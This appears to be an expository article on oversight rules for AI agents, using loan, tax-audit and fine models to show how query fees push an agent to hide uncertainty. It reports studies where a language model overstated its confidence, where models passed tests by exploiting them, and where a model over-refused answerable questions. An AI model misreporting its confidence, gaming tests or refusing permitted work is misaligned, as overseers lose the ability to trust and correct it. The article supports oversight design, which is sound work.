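# Query rules for overseeing an AI that give it no incentive to hide its uncertainty

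## Why charging an AI for questions can make it hide its doubts

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as writing and running code, comparing suppliers or fetching goods in a warehouse. Many agents can stop before a doubtful step and consult a person. A query rule sets when the agent consults someone, how much reward it loses for doing so, and how often somebody checks the work it does alone. The theory of these rules draws heavily on economics, because lenders, insurers and tax offices have long dealt with people who know things that these institutions can learn only by paying for a check.

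The *overseer* is the person or organisation responsible for the result, but the agent often has better information about what may go wrong. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to pull an item off a top shelf at high speed. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator on the floor cannot see. Usually the agent's extra information is less specific, just a rough estimate of whether the job will go well. The agent's *belief*, written p, is its private probability that its intended action is right. Its *report* is what it tells the overseer about that probability, and the two can differ.

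A *query* is a consultation with the overseer before the agent acts. The agent triggers it by asking or by reporting that it is unsure. An *audit* is a resource-intensive check, started by the overseer, of a report or an action the agent took without a query. The *query fee* is the reward the agent loses for each query, and the *penalty* is the reward it loses when an audit finds an error. An agent *understates its uncertainty* when it reports more confidence than its belief supports, or acts alone when its belief calls for a query.

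Fees exist because queries use up somebody's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that have stopped work and are waiting for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, the other whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The paper's model includes the costs of the interruption, the answer and the delay, and lets an agent search old records instead of asking. In one worked case, the agent should ask at once if the interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. A central controller makes every decision in that model, so no agent hides anything, and asking later is the right response to a higher interruption cost.

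Asking too few questions can do much more harm. The benchmark *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that agents need and measures whether they notice. Pass rates of 75–89% with complete information fell to 4–24% when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The benchmark tests judgement rather than incentives, but it gives an idea of how much performance can suffer when an agent doesn't ask.

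### A worked example

Take an overseer for whom a right action is worth 1 and a wrong one −4. A query costs the overseer 0.5 and always ends in the right action, so it is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent acts alone with belief p, the overseer can expect

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.

A query is the better choice when 5p − 4 is less than 0.5, that is, when p is below 0.9. So 0.9 is the overseer's preferred *cut-off*, the belief below which it wants a query.

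This argument depends partly on the assumption that a query always produces the right action. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove that the best rule for seeking help is a cut-off on the value of support, which is the probability that help would materially improve the output. An agent with grave doubts gains nothing from asking an overseer who knows no better. If the overseer is always right, the value of support is 1 − p, and a cut-off on belief is equivalent. The failure that matters here is acting alone when help would have improved the result, which they call "missed support".

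The agent's reward follows a different sum. It earns 1 for acting, right or wrong, because the overseer does not see the outcome unless it audits. The overseer audits with probability a, and if the audit finds an error the agent loses F. Acting alone therefore brings the agent 1 − aF(1 − p) on average. A query brings it 1 − f for certain, where f is the query fee. The agent does better by acting alone when the expected penalty aF(1 − p) is smaller than f, so its own cut-off is

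p* = 1 − f/(aF).

Four settings of the rule show how far this can drift from the 0.9 that the overseer wants.

| Query fee f | Audit probability a | Penalty F | Expected penalty for an error, aF | Agent's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the agent's charge for a query equals the overseer's cost, 0.5. An agent with belief 0.6 acts as if it were sure, because its expected penalty for acting is only 0.4. The overseer's expected payoff from that action is −1, compared with 0.5 from a query. Every agent with a belief between 0.5 and 0.9 makes the same choice. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the overseer averages −0.25 per task before audit costs, compared with 0.55 under the right cut-off.

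Having the agent report its confidence as a number instead of asking a question doesn't remove its incentive to hide doubt. Suppose the overseer announces that any report below 0.9 will trigger a query. The agent with belief 0.6 will then report 0.9 or more, because an honest report would lose it 0.1. This rule is not *incentive-compatible*, which would require that no agent gain by misreporting.

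The next two rows each show a change that fixes this. Raising the penalty to 50 makes the expected penalty at belief 0.9 equal to the fee of 0.5, and lowering the fee to 0.1 instead also makes the two equal at that belief. Only the product aF enters the formula, so a larger penalty can substitute for more frequent audits, within limits that the economics of tax enforcement has explored at length.

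Removing the fee entirely (f = 0) makes the agent query too often. It queries whenever it has any doubt, because acting risks a penalty and querying doesn't. At a belief of 0.97, the overseer would have expected 0.85 from the action but gets 0.5 from the query. Something similar happened in training experiments with *Abstain-R1* (2026), a language model that learns to decline questions it cannot answer. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became very good at refusing unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply and false refusals rose. Refusing differs from querying because no overseer supplies the answer, but the incentive is the same.

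At the other extreme, if the overseer never audits or never penalises, any positive fee stops the agent from asking. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent in nearly that position. It is paid whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds, and only the risk to its reputation discourages it from overstating its confidence. When they put a language model in this role, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks where they had told it to expect failure.

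The example also assumes that the overseer announces a, f and F in advance and then keeps to them. Economists call the ability to bind oneself in this way *commitment*. The overseer might later prefer to skip an audit, because it costs money and, in this example, comes after the action is over.

### When a fee does no harm

The overseer's cut-off has the same form as the agent's, which is 1 − f/(aF). A wrong action leaves the overseer 5 worse off than a right one (−4 instead of 1), and a query leaves it 0.5 worse off, so its cut-off is 1 − 0.5/5. The two cut-offs agree when f = 0.5 and aF = 5, meaning that the agent's fee equals the overseer's loss from a query, and the agent's average penalty for an error equals the overseer's loss from that error. A fee of 0.5 is then harmless and even useful, because it makes the agent weigh the overseer's time as the overseer does.

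The overseer catches only one error in ten, so a penalty of 10 gives the agent an expected penalty of 1 for an error that causes a loss of 5. The agent still pays the full fee for help, so a query seems five times as expensive as it should relative to the risk it removes. The overseer can raise the penalty to 50, which makes the expected penalty equal the full loss, or cut the fee to a fifth, which scales it down by the same factor as the expected penalty.

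The first repair is familiar from the theory of damages in law and economics. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award more than the harm done if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula divides the harm by the chance of being found liable. For a harm of 5 and a chance of one in ten, the penalty is 50, as in the second row of the table.

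Researchers who train AI systems with a penalty for queries mostly work in settings where every error is caught, because they grade every answer. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward an assistant for the accuracy of its final answer, minus a stated penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the answer. Asking a question therefore raises the expected reward exactly when the accuracy it should add exceeds the penalty. The trained assistant adjusted its questions to the stated penalty, including penalties not used in training, and its accuracy went up. In *The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati (2025), agent and overseer share a single reward, which subtracts 0.1 when the agent asks, 0.1 when the human steps in and 50 for each unsafe move on a simulated grid. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero,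 and the agent still asked only part of the time. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), showed that an agent that shares the human's reward and is unsure what it is has a reason to defer anyway, provided the human chooses well.

The exact reward scheme matters too. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a household robot that gets 1 for acting alone and being right, −1 for acting alone and being wrong, 1 − f for a query it needed, and −f for a query it didn't need, where f is the fee. To maximize its average reward, the robot should act alone when its belief that it is right exceeds (2 − f)/3. Even if questions were free, it should act alone when that belief exceeds two thirds, because a needless question forfeits the reward of 1. A second version of the training sets one penalty for asking and another for an error made without asking. The robot then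 queries when the estimated need for a query exceeds the first penalty divided by the second. This ratio equals f/(aF) from the running example when every error is caught.

A fee can be too high even when the overseer sees every error. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a small coding model under a budget for the average number of questions per task. Their method enforces the budget with a fee, the reward lost per question, which rises while the model is over budget and falls while it is under. A budget of 0.75 questions lifted the average share of tests passed from 0.690 to 0.761 in the better of two runs, with slightly fewer questions than the untrained model asked. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 left the model worse than it was before training. Those tight budgets had one run each, and runs at the same budget could differ by a few points, so the size of the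 drop is uncertain, but a drop is what the formula predicts for a fee above the true cost. In the running example, a fee of 2.5 with a penalty of 50 also produces a cut-off of 0.5, even though the agent bears the whole loss from its errors.

However, a single fee and penalty cannot suit every action. Suppose the agent fixes typing errors in an internal note, where a wrong action is worth 0, and also deletes customer records, where a wrong action is worth −49. Each query still lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.5. The overseer now wants the agent to query when its belief that the action is right is below 0.5 for the note and below 0.99 for the records. Under the repaired rule, with f = 0.5 and F = 50, the agent uses a threshold of 0.9 for both. At a belief of 0.95 it deletes the records, from which the overseer expects −1.5, and at 0.7 it queries about a typing error that the overseer would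 prefer it to fix without asking.

Fixing this requires a penalty that scales with the loss an error would cause. At the same fee and audit rate, the penalty would be 10 for the note and 500 for the records. The overseer need not know the stakes in advance, because it can announce that the penalty will be ten times whatever loss the audit finds. But the scaled penalty will guide the agent only if the agent can foresee the loss.

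### What carries over from loans and taxes

Economists use the term *costly state verification* for models in which one party knows a fact and the other can learn it only through a check that uses up resources. The term goes back to Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In Townsend's model, one of two parties, the owner, has a varying income that nobody else can see unless a check reveals it, which it does without error. Before anyone knows the income, the two parties agree which incomes will lead to a check and how much the owner will pay. Once the income arrives, the owner announces whether a check will take place.

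Townsend calls such an agreement consistent, meaning incentive-compatible, if the owner has no reason to depart from it, and proves that this is equivalent to two conditions. First, the payment must be one fixed sum whenever there is no check, because it cannot depend on something that only the owner knows. Second, whenever the agreement calls for a check, the payment plus the cost of the check must be less than that sum, because otherwise the owner would keep quiet and pay the fixed sum instead.

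In the AI case, the agent takes the owner's place, its confidence replaces income, its report replaces the announcement, and a query replaces the check. Before any audit, an agent that acts alone earns 1 whatever its belief, which corresponds to the fixed sum. But the second condition fails because a query leaves the agent with 1 − f, which is less than it gets by keeping quiet. Without audits, then, no positive fee is incentive-compatible. Townsend's owner accepts the check because it brings a smaller payment, whereas the agent in the running example accepts a query only to escape the expected penalty.

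Taxes are the closer match for audits. An agent hides doubt to avoid the fee, much as a taxpayer hides income to avoid tax. A tax office has most reason to check people who declare little income, because under-declaring is the profitable lie, and an overseer likewise has to check agents that declare little doubt. High reported confidence therefore corresponds to low declared income. Verification also takes two forms. The agent's own admission of doubt triggers a query, while audits cover cases where the agent avoided a query by reporting confidence or acting without asking.

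Townsend's model differs from AI oversight in several ways. His check only reveals a fact and uses up resources, so both parties want as few checks as honesty allows. A query also improves the agent's action, so the overseer would want some queries even if the agent never misreported. Real overseers make mistakes, but the model assumes that checks are always accurate. It also assumes that the owner works out the best response to the rule, while an AI agent's behaviour comes from training and may not be the best response to any stated rule.

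The most serious mismatch is in what the checked party knows. A borrower or taxpayer knows their own income, so a check that contradicts their declaration proves a lie, and an honest person need not fear the penalty, however large. Tong's robot is in nearly the same position because it has detected the broken bracket. Most agents have only a probability that their action is right. An honest agent with a belief of 0.95 is wrong one time in twenty, while an agent that acts at 0.6 and claims 0.95 is still right more often than not. If one action in ten is audited and the penalty is 50, the honest agent has a 0.5% chance of losing 50 on each task and the other agent has a 4% chance. The penalty deters false claims only through this difference in odds, and the honest agent still loses an average of 0.25 per task.

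A long record of outcomes can show that an agent's reported confidence is inaccurate, but not whether its beliefs are wrong or it is misreporting them. If events it calls 95% likely happen only 60% of the time, either could be the cause. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by giving the language model its true chance of success, so any gap between that figure and the one it reported had to come from the incentives.

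## A borrower whose income is checked only when he cannot pay

Townsend asked why payments in ordinary contracts often don't vary with the outcome. A company's bond pays the same sum after a good year and a superb one, and an insurance policy often pays nothing for a small loss. If both sides could see the outcome, they could usually share the risk better with a payment that varied with it. Townsend traced the rigidity to the cost of verifying the outcome. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, later showed that the best contract in a simple model of borrowing and lending is the *standard debt contract*, an ordinary loan with a fixed repayment. Their argument shows what can keep people honest when most of their reports go unchecked, and a query fee removes part of that incentive.

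A borrower needs money for a project whose income, y, is uncertain. Both sides know how likely each income is, but only the borrower sees the actual income. The lender can check it at a fixed cost, and a check always reveals the true figure. The rule for checks is *deterministic*, meaning that for each income the borrower might report, the lender either always checks or never does. Both sides can fully commit to the contract, which the lecture notes *Financial Contracts and Enforcement* compare to having an outside court that enforces it perfectly.

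Some smaller assumptions matter too. The borrower can never pay more than he has. Both parties care only about averages, so a guaranteed 20 is worth as much to them as an even chance of 0 or 40. Townsend's borrower bears the cost of the check, but Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, has the lender pay it, which makes the arithmetic easier. Goldstein, in *Financial Contracting*, points out the less obvious assumption that the borrower cannot take any money before a check, yet can keep whatever is left after the repayment if there is no check.

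### What keeps the reports honest

Suppose the contract sets a payment of 30 for a reported income of 60 and 50 for a reported income of 80, and the lender never checks either report. A borrower who earns 80 will report 60 and pay 30 instead of 50. Whenever two unchecked reports carry different payments, the borrower will choose the one with the lower payment, so every unchecked report must carry the same payment, D. This *constant-payment condition* is why a bond pays the same amount whether the borrower has a good year or a superb one.

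Lacker's *Why Is There Debt?* derives a similar condition in a model with no checks. A farmer borrows wheat and repays it after the harvest. He can hide part of the harvest from the lender, but he can't display more than he has. So his payment can stay level or fall as the harvest grows, but it can't rise, because he would hide the extra wheat. After the worst possible harvest he can pay no more than that harvest, so he never pays more than that after a better one. If the worst harvest is zero, the lender can collect nothing and has no reason to lend without some checks.

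The payment after a checked report can never be above D. If D is 40 and a borrower who reports 50 is checked and then owes 45, he will report 70 instead, pay 40 and avoid the check.

Once both conditions hold, a borrower can't gain by lying. Let D be 40, with a check on every report below 40. A borrower with 75 owes 40 if he is honest, and he still owes 40 if he reports 55. If he reports 30, the check finds the rest of his income and the lender can still collect 40 under the contract. A borrower with 30 can't report 40 or more, because he would have to pay 40, and if he reports 20, the check finds the 30. The lender doesn't need a fine, as long as a report below 40 always leads to a check and the check never errs.

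### Why the best contract is a loan

Many contracts meet these conditions, including one in which the lender checks every borrower. If the lender needs a given amount on average, the borrower keeps whatever the project earns beyond that amount and the cost of the checks, so the contract with the fewest checks is best for him.

The lender should check incomes below D and no others. A borrower with less than D cannot pay D, and if the lender accepted a smaller payment without a check, everyone else would claim to be poor. Checking an income above D costs money and cannot bring in more than D.

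The contract must also set what the borrower pays after a check. The more the lender collects from borrowers who can't pay D, the less it needs from the others, so D can be lower, and a lower D means fewer checks. The lender should therefore take the whole income of any such borrower, which means a borrower with income y pays min(y, D). Attar and Campioni define the standard debt contract this way in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, with a fixed repayment, bankruptcy exactly when income falls short of it, and maximum recovery in bankruptcy.

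Goldstein proves this by replacing any honest contract whose unchecked payment is D with a loan that has the same D. The lender then collects at least as much at every income and checks no more often. If the lender now earns more than it needs, D can be lowered until the lender just breaks even, which removes still more checks, and the borrower gains the savings.

Townsend had a different reason for checking the lowest incomes. His borrower dislikes risk. When the cost of a check is fixed and the lender doesn't mind risk, moving checks from higher incomes to lower ones, without making them more frequent, makes what the borrower ends up with vary less. After a check, Townsend's borrower keeps a constant positive amount, whereas Gale and Hellwig's keeps nothing unless he too dislikes risk. Townsend also reads the model as insurance, where the policyholder files a claim and goes through verification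 only when the loss exceeds a deductible.

The proof of the debt contract works for any distribution of incomes, although the size of D depends on the distribution. Not every simple rule is this robust. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) considers an agent who prefers higher actions than the principal does and may choose any action up to a cap. The agent takes the smaller of its ideal action and the cap, which has the same form as min(y, D). But if the agent's ideal is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and the principal's is 0.1 lower in each case, offering only the actions 0.4 and 0.9 is better for the principal than any cap.

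### A loan that needs 28

Let income be spread evenly from 0 to 100, let a check cost the lender 10, and let the lender need 28 on average. With a repayment of D, the borrower can pay in full with probability 1 − D/100. Otherwise he hands over his whole income, which averages D/2. The lender collects

D(1 − D/100) + (D/100)(D/2) = D − D²/200.

Checks happen with probability D/100 and cost 10 each, or D/10 on average. The lender breaks even when

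D − D²/200 − D/10 = 28,

and D = 40 solves this, since 40 − 8 − 4 = 28. (So does 140, but no income is that high.) The repayment is 40, and the lender checks 40% of the time.

If the lender let a bankrupt borrower keep 36% of his income, it would have to raise the repayment to 50 to still get its 28, and it would check his income half the time. The average cost of checks would rise from 4 to 5, and the borrower's average share would fall from 18 to 17. So the borrower is better off on average when the lender treats bankrupts harshly.

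Other repayments divide the project's average income of 50 as follows.

| Repayment D | Share of loans checked | Average cost of checks | Lender's average net income | Borrower's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 40 | 40% | 4 | 28 | 18 |
| 60 | 60% | 6 | 36 | 8 |
| 80 | 80% | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

The lender can't get more than 40.5, because raising the repayment above 90 adds more in checking costs than it brings in. So the lender won't fund a project that needs 45 under these terms, even though the project earns 50 on average. Gale and Hellwig find a related loss when the size of the investment can vary. Investment is never above the level that would be best if the lender could see income for free, and it is below that level whenever costly bankruptcy is possible.

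Checks also become more frequent here when they cost more. The lender recovers the higher cost through a higher repayment, which puts more borrowers in default. If a check costs 20 instead of 10, the repayment has to rise to about 51.7 for the lender to get its 28, so checks happen about 52% of the time. This isn't true of every version of the model. In one of Townsend's insurance examples, a check uses up a share of the insurance payment. Checks always happen when the share is zero, and they disappear along with the insurance as the share approaches one.

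### The same conditions in a query rule

The agent is in the borrower's position, and we assume for now that there are no audits. The overseer announces that it will query the agent if the agent reports a belief below 0.9 and will otherwise let it act alone. The constant-payment condition then requires the same reward for every report that avoids a query. If a report of 0.99 earned 1.1 and a report of 0.92 earned 1, every agent that meant to act alone would report 0.99, and the number would carry no information. An overseer that sees how the action turned out is less constrained, because it can make the reward depend on the result as well as the report.

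An agent should query when it is less sure its action is right, much as a lender checks when income is low, but the reasons differ. The lender checks poor borrowers because they can't pay D, while the overseer wants queries from a doubtful agent because help is worth most then. In the running example, a right action is worth 1 to the overseer, a wrong one −4 and a query 0.5, so querying instead of acting unaided gains the overseer 1.5 when the agent's belief is 0.6 but only 0.25 when it is 0.85. Queries should also be rarer when they burden the overseer more, unlike the checks on the loan. If the payoff from a query fell from 0.5 to 0, the overseer's preferred cut-off would drop from 0.9 to 0.8.

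For an AI agent, the limit on payments after a check means that truthfully reporting low confidence must earn at least as much reward as falsely reporting high confidence. A query fee breaks this condition because it lowers the reward for the truthful report below the reward for the false one. The rest of the rule still holds, since the reward for acting alone is constant and low reports trigger queries, but no agent that cares about its reward will report low confidence.

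The loan works because a borrower who avoids a check pays D, the most he can owe. As Goldstein observes, the lender can leave a report unchecked only if that report brings it the maximum payment. A borrower can therefore cheat only by claiming a low income, and every such claim leads to a check. Under a query fee, the agent's best outcome is to act alone, so it gains by claiming high confidence, which nobody checks. A borrower with an income of 30 also cannot make a payment of 40 to pass as richer, but an agent with a belief of 0.6 can report 0.95 as easily as 0.6.

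Dropping the fee only just restores the condition. The agent earns 1 whether it acts alone or queries, so it gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth. Townsend assumes that an indifferent borrower avoids the check. An agent with the same habit would need a small bonus for each query, say a reward of 1.01 instead of 1. But an agent with a belief of 0.97 would then report 0.6 to collect the bonus, leading to a query the overseer didn't need. A rich borrower who falsely claims he cannot pay gets caught, because the check reveals his income. A query can reveal the right action but not the agent's earlier belief. Without a check that reveals that belief, the overseer can't discourage both false doubt and false confidence.

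### The price of checking honest people

Under the debt contract every borrower tells the truth, so the checks, which cost the lender in the example an average of 4 per loan, never catch a liar. They only deter lying. Once a borrower has reported, the lender would rather skip the check, which is why Schosser and Wilhelm (2018), in *Costly state verification and truthtelling*, call it an "empty threat" unless something commits the lender to carrying it out.

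Money is better spent on querying honest agents, because each query replaces a doubtful action with a right one. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and every agent reports truthfully, a cut-off of 0.9 leads to queries on 80% of tasks, at an average cost of 0.4 per task.

Audits of honest agents resemble the lender's checks much more closely, because they come after the action and can't improve it. Suppose the overseer keeps the fee of 0.5 and uses audits to deter false confidence, but has to follow a deterministic rule. It must then audit every report of 0.9 or more, because if it left even one value unaudited, say 0.93, every doubtful agent would report 0.93. Since each audit is certain, a penalty of 5 for an error is enough to put the agent's own cut-off at 0.9. The agents become honest, but the overseer has to look at every task, answering queries on 80% and auditing the other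 20%. If an audit costs as much as a query, the audits lower the overseer's average payoff by 0.1 per task, from 0.55 to 0.45.

The lender avoids this because it only has to guard against false claims of poverty, and it already checks every borrower who says he cannot pay. An overseer that penalizes queries also has to guard against false reports of confidence, and under a deterministic rule it can do so only by auditing every confident report. Townsend found that random checks can do better, and he regarded the restriction to deterministic checks as perhaps the most troublesome in his model.

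## A taxpayer facing random audits

A tax office has much the same problem as a lender, but it can also pick returns to audit at random, so a taxpayer tempted to lie has to weigh the tax he would save against the chance of an audit. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out which random audit rules are efficient for an office that wants to collect as much as it can.

For each level of declared wealth, the office chooses a payment before any audit, a payment after one, and the probability of an audit. It announces all three in advance and keeps to them. Both sides care only about average payoffs, and audits are always accurate. Money is the only incentive, and the office may never pay a taxpayer more than he has paid in. Everyone lies if they would gain money by it. "There's no such thing in the model as an honest taxpayer," Border says in the Los Angeles Times' *Reward for Truth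 on a 1040 Could Pay, Study Finds* (1986).

### Paying first and getting some of it back

*Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) restates the model as a sequence of steps. The taxpayer hands over an advance, which he declares to be everything he has. He can't hand over more than he owns, so he can only pretend to be poorer than he is. The office then audits him with probability *a*, which depends on the size of the advance. If the audit turns up hidden wealth, the office seizes everything. Otherwise it pays a refund, which may depend on whether it audited him. The tax is the advance minus the refund.

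Suppose people own either 20 or 100, and the office wants 20 from the poor and 60 from the rich. A rich person who tells the truth hands over 100 and gets 40 back. If he hands over 20 and hides the rest, he loses 100 when there is an audit and 20 when there isn't, an average of

100a + 20(1 − a) = 20 + 80a.

A rich person gains nothing by lying once this average reaches 60, so the office needs a = (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5, which means auditing half of the people who claim to own 20. A deterministic rule would have to audit all of them, because without any audits every rich person would claim 20. If half of the population is poor and an audit costs 10, randomising cuts the average audit cost per taxpayer from 5 to 2.5, and the office collects just as much.

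The saving is possible because the deterministic rule imposes a larger expected penalty for lying than it needs to. Under that rule, a rich taxpayer who lies is certain to be audited and lose 100, but an average loss of 60 would be enough to keep him honest.

### Why honest people get refunds

Now add people who own 60, and let the three groups be equally large. The office wants an average tax of 20, 40 and 60 from them. Kattwinkel and Preusser's formulas give this rule:

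| Declared wealth | Audit probability | Tax without an audit | Tax after an audit that confirms the claim | Average tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | no audits | 60 |

Audits become rarer as declared wealth rises because smaller lies save less. If he escapes an audit, a person with 100 saves 40 by declaring 20, but only 10 by declaring 60. If he is audited, either lie costs him an extra 40. Deterring the bigger lie therefore takes a 50% chance of an audit, while 20% is enough for the smaller one.

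The refund in the middle row lets the office do fewer audits. An honest person with 60 pays 50 if he isn't audited and nothing if he is, which averages 40. The office could instead charge him a flat 40, but then it would have to audit a third of the claims of 60 rather than a fifth. Until it audits, the office can't tell a rich liar who declares 60 from an honest person. Charging both of them 50 instead of 40 makes the lie less attractive, and the refund gives the extra money back only to the honest person.

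People with 20 get no refund because the office wants all 20 from them on average. It couldn't make up for a refund by charging them more when there is no audit, since they have only 20.

The general formula combines these two cases. Let R(w) be the average tax on a person with wealth w. To stop him from declaring a smaller amount c, the audit probability for that claim must satisfy both

a ≥ (R(w) − c)/(w − c) and a ≥ (R(w) − R(c))/w.

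The bound on the left holds because a liar who escapes an audit pays at most c. The bound on the right comes from the refund. At best, honest people who declare c pay their whole average tax R(c) when there is no audit, so a liar pays at most aw + R(c) on average. The office uses the lowest probability that satisfies both bounds for every w above c. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that this probability never rises with the claim, and that richer claimants get the maximum refund when an audit confirms their honesty.

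They also let the office pay rewards out of its own funds, which Border and Sobel had ruled out. If the office could pay up to 100 on top of returning the advance, it would need to audit only one in ten of the claims of 60. Large rewards can replace audits in the middle row, but the office must still audit half of the claims of 20.

Caltech's *The Tax Compliance* (1986) describes an earlier comparison by Reinganum and Wilde, which found that auditing everyone who declares less than a cut-off is more efficient than auditing returns at random. Border and Sobel improved on both methods. To collect an average of 40 from the three groups above, an office that ignored the declarations would have to audit 50% of returns. An office that audited every claim of 20 and charged everyone else 50 would audit 33%, while one that used the rule in the table would audit 23%.

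Border didn't expect refunds for honesty to become law. If two people both told the truth, only the one who was audited would get money back, and lawmakers might not want to pay citizens for doing their duty. Which groups should receive refunds also depends on how incomes are distributed, so the scheme would need fine-tuning.

### When certain audits are worth their cost

Kattwinkel and Preusser prove that an efficient rule avoids randomness only if it collects the same amount as a standard debt contract, which takes everything a person has up to a fixed amount D. The proof assumes that any level of wealth in the range is possible. Someone with 30 who owes a debt of 60 loses all 30 by telling the truth. If he claims to have 20, he keeps 10 unless he is audited, and an audit can't leave him any worse off than telling the truth. He is therefore tempted to lie unless an audit is certain. The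 example with wealth of 20 and 100 needed fewer audits because nobody in it had 30.

So the lender has to check every bankrupt borrower because it treats them so harshly. In the loan from the previous section, the best deterministic contract got the lender the 28 it needed with a repayment of 40 and checks on 40% of loans, at an average cost of 4. Suppose instead that the borrower pays, on average, 72.5% of his income if he earns up to 60, and 43.5 if he earns more. Using the probabilities given by the formula, the lender then checks about 24% of loans, at an average cost of 2.4. It still gets its 28, and the borrower keeps 19.6 on average instead of 18. A poor borrower who keeps something when he tells the truth has something to lose by lying, so leniency makes checks rarer here, whereas it made them more frequent under the deterministic contract.

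In 1989, Mookherjee and Png extended the case for random audits to taxpayers who dislike risk. They studied a government that wants to redistribute income and can observe a person's income only at a cost. They found that, in very general circumstances, the government should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports prove truthful. The same analysis covers insurance claims.

If a caught liar ends up strictly worse off than he would have been by telling the truth, the government can audit almost always instead of always without tempting him to lie. People who dislike risk suffer badly when they are left with almost nothing, so a good rule usually leaves honest people with enough that a caught liar can be made worse off than they are. If the government also charges people slightly more when there is no audit and returns the money as a reward when an audit confirms their report,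 an honest person barely minds the small gamble, but a liar pays the extra charge and never gets the reward.

Random audits can also change what an insurer covers. Townsend's deterministic insurance contract has a deductible, so it pays nothing for small losses. *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (1999) finds that paying something on small claims may be optimal if people are less averse to a given gamble when they are richer.

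Boyd and Smith, in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?* (1994), put realistic figures into a lending model and found that random checks would bring only a small gain over ordinary debt. A small gain is to be expected when defaults are rare, because for a loan of fixed size, randomising can't save more than the checks would cost without it. If a lender had to check three loans in a hundred at a cost of 10 each, it would spend only 0.3 per loan on checks.

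The possible saving is larger for an overseer that charges a query fee, because its deterministic rule has to audit every confident report, and overseers hope such reports will be common.

### Large penalties in place of frequent audits

The tax office in the first example had to audit half of the low claims because it could take at most 100 from a liar. If it could fine him 1,000, it would need to audit only about 4% of them.

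Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, concluded more generally that if offenders care only about averages, the authorities can halve the chance of conviction and double the punishment without changing the number of offences, while saving on police and courts. The cheapest policy is then a very high punishment with a chance of conviction close to zero. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish convicts severely but catch rather few offenders. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) gives the same trade-off for taxes. If a firm that understates its profit loses π times the tax it tried to evade whenever it is audited, an audit probability of 1/π deters it.

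The same trade is possible in the running example of the AI agent. With a query fee of 0.5, any audit probability a and penalty F with aF = 5 put the agent's cut-off at 0.9. The agent then carries out one task in five without a query, and an audit again costs 0.5.

| Penalty for an error | Audit probability for confident reports | Share of all tasks audited | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
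| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.549 |

The top row shows the deterministic rule from the previous section. A penalty of 50 recovers nine tenths of what that rule loses. Raising the penalty to 500 adds only 0.009 per task, so the overseer has little reason to set it that high, even ignoring the problems that extreme penalties cause.

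People can't pay fines larger than their wealth, and they may hide that wealth. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* (Polinsky, 2006) considers offenders who claim to be too poor to pay. The best fine for lying about this is the fine for the original offence divided by the probability of an audit, so if the original fine is 100 and the chance of an audit is one in four, the fine for lying should be 400. Unless audits are cheap enough to check every such claim, some people who could have paid still lie under the best policy.

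The training process can limit how much an AI agent has to lose from a penalty. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and an audit penalizes the eighth, the eighth scores about −2.65 whether the penalty was 5 or 500. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that the effect of heavy penalties has a ceiling of this kind. In its experiments, some answers pass a test by exploiting it, and a stronger test that takes more resources to run serves as the audit. Auditing individual answers with probability 0.33 and a penalty of 2.5 failed to stop the cheating. Becker's trade would call for a larger penalty, but under this kind of rescaling, increasing the penalty may add almost no deterrence.

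Attitudes to risk also complicate this trade-off. Becker argued that offenders who dislike risk strengthen the case for rare, heavy punishment, because it deters them more than frequent, light punishment with the same average. But Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, count the burden of risk on people who still commit the act, and find that the best fine may be well below the maximum.

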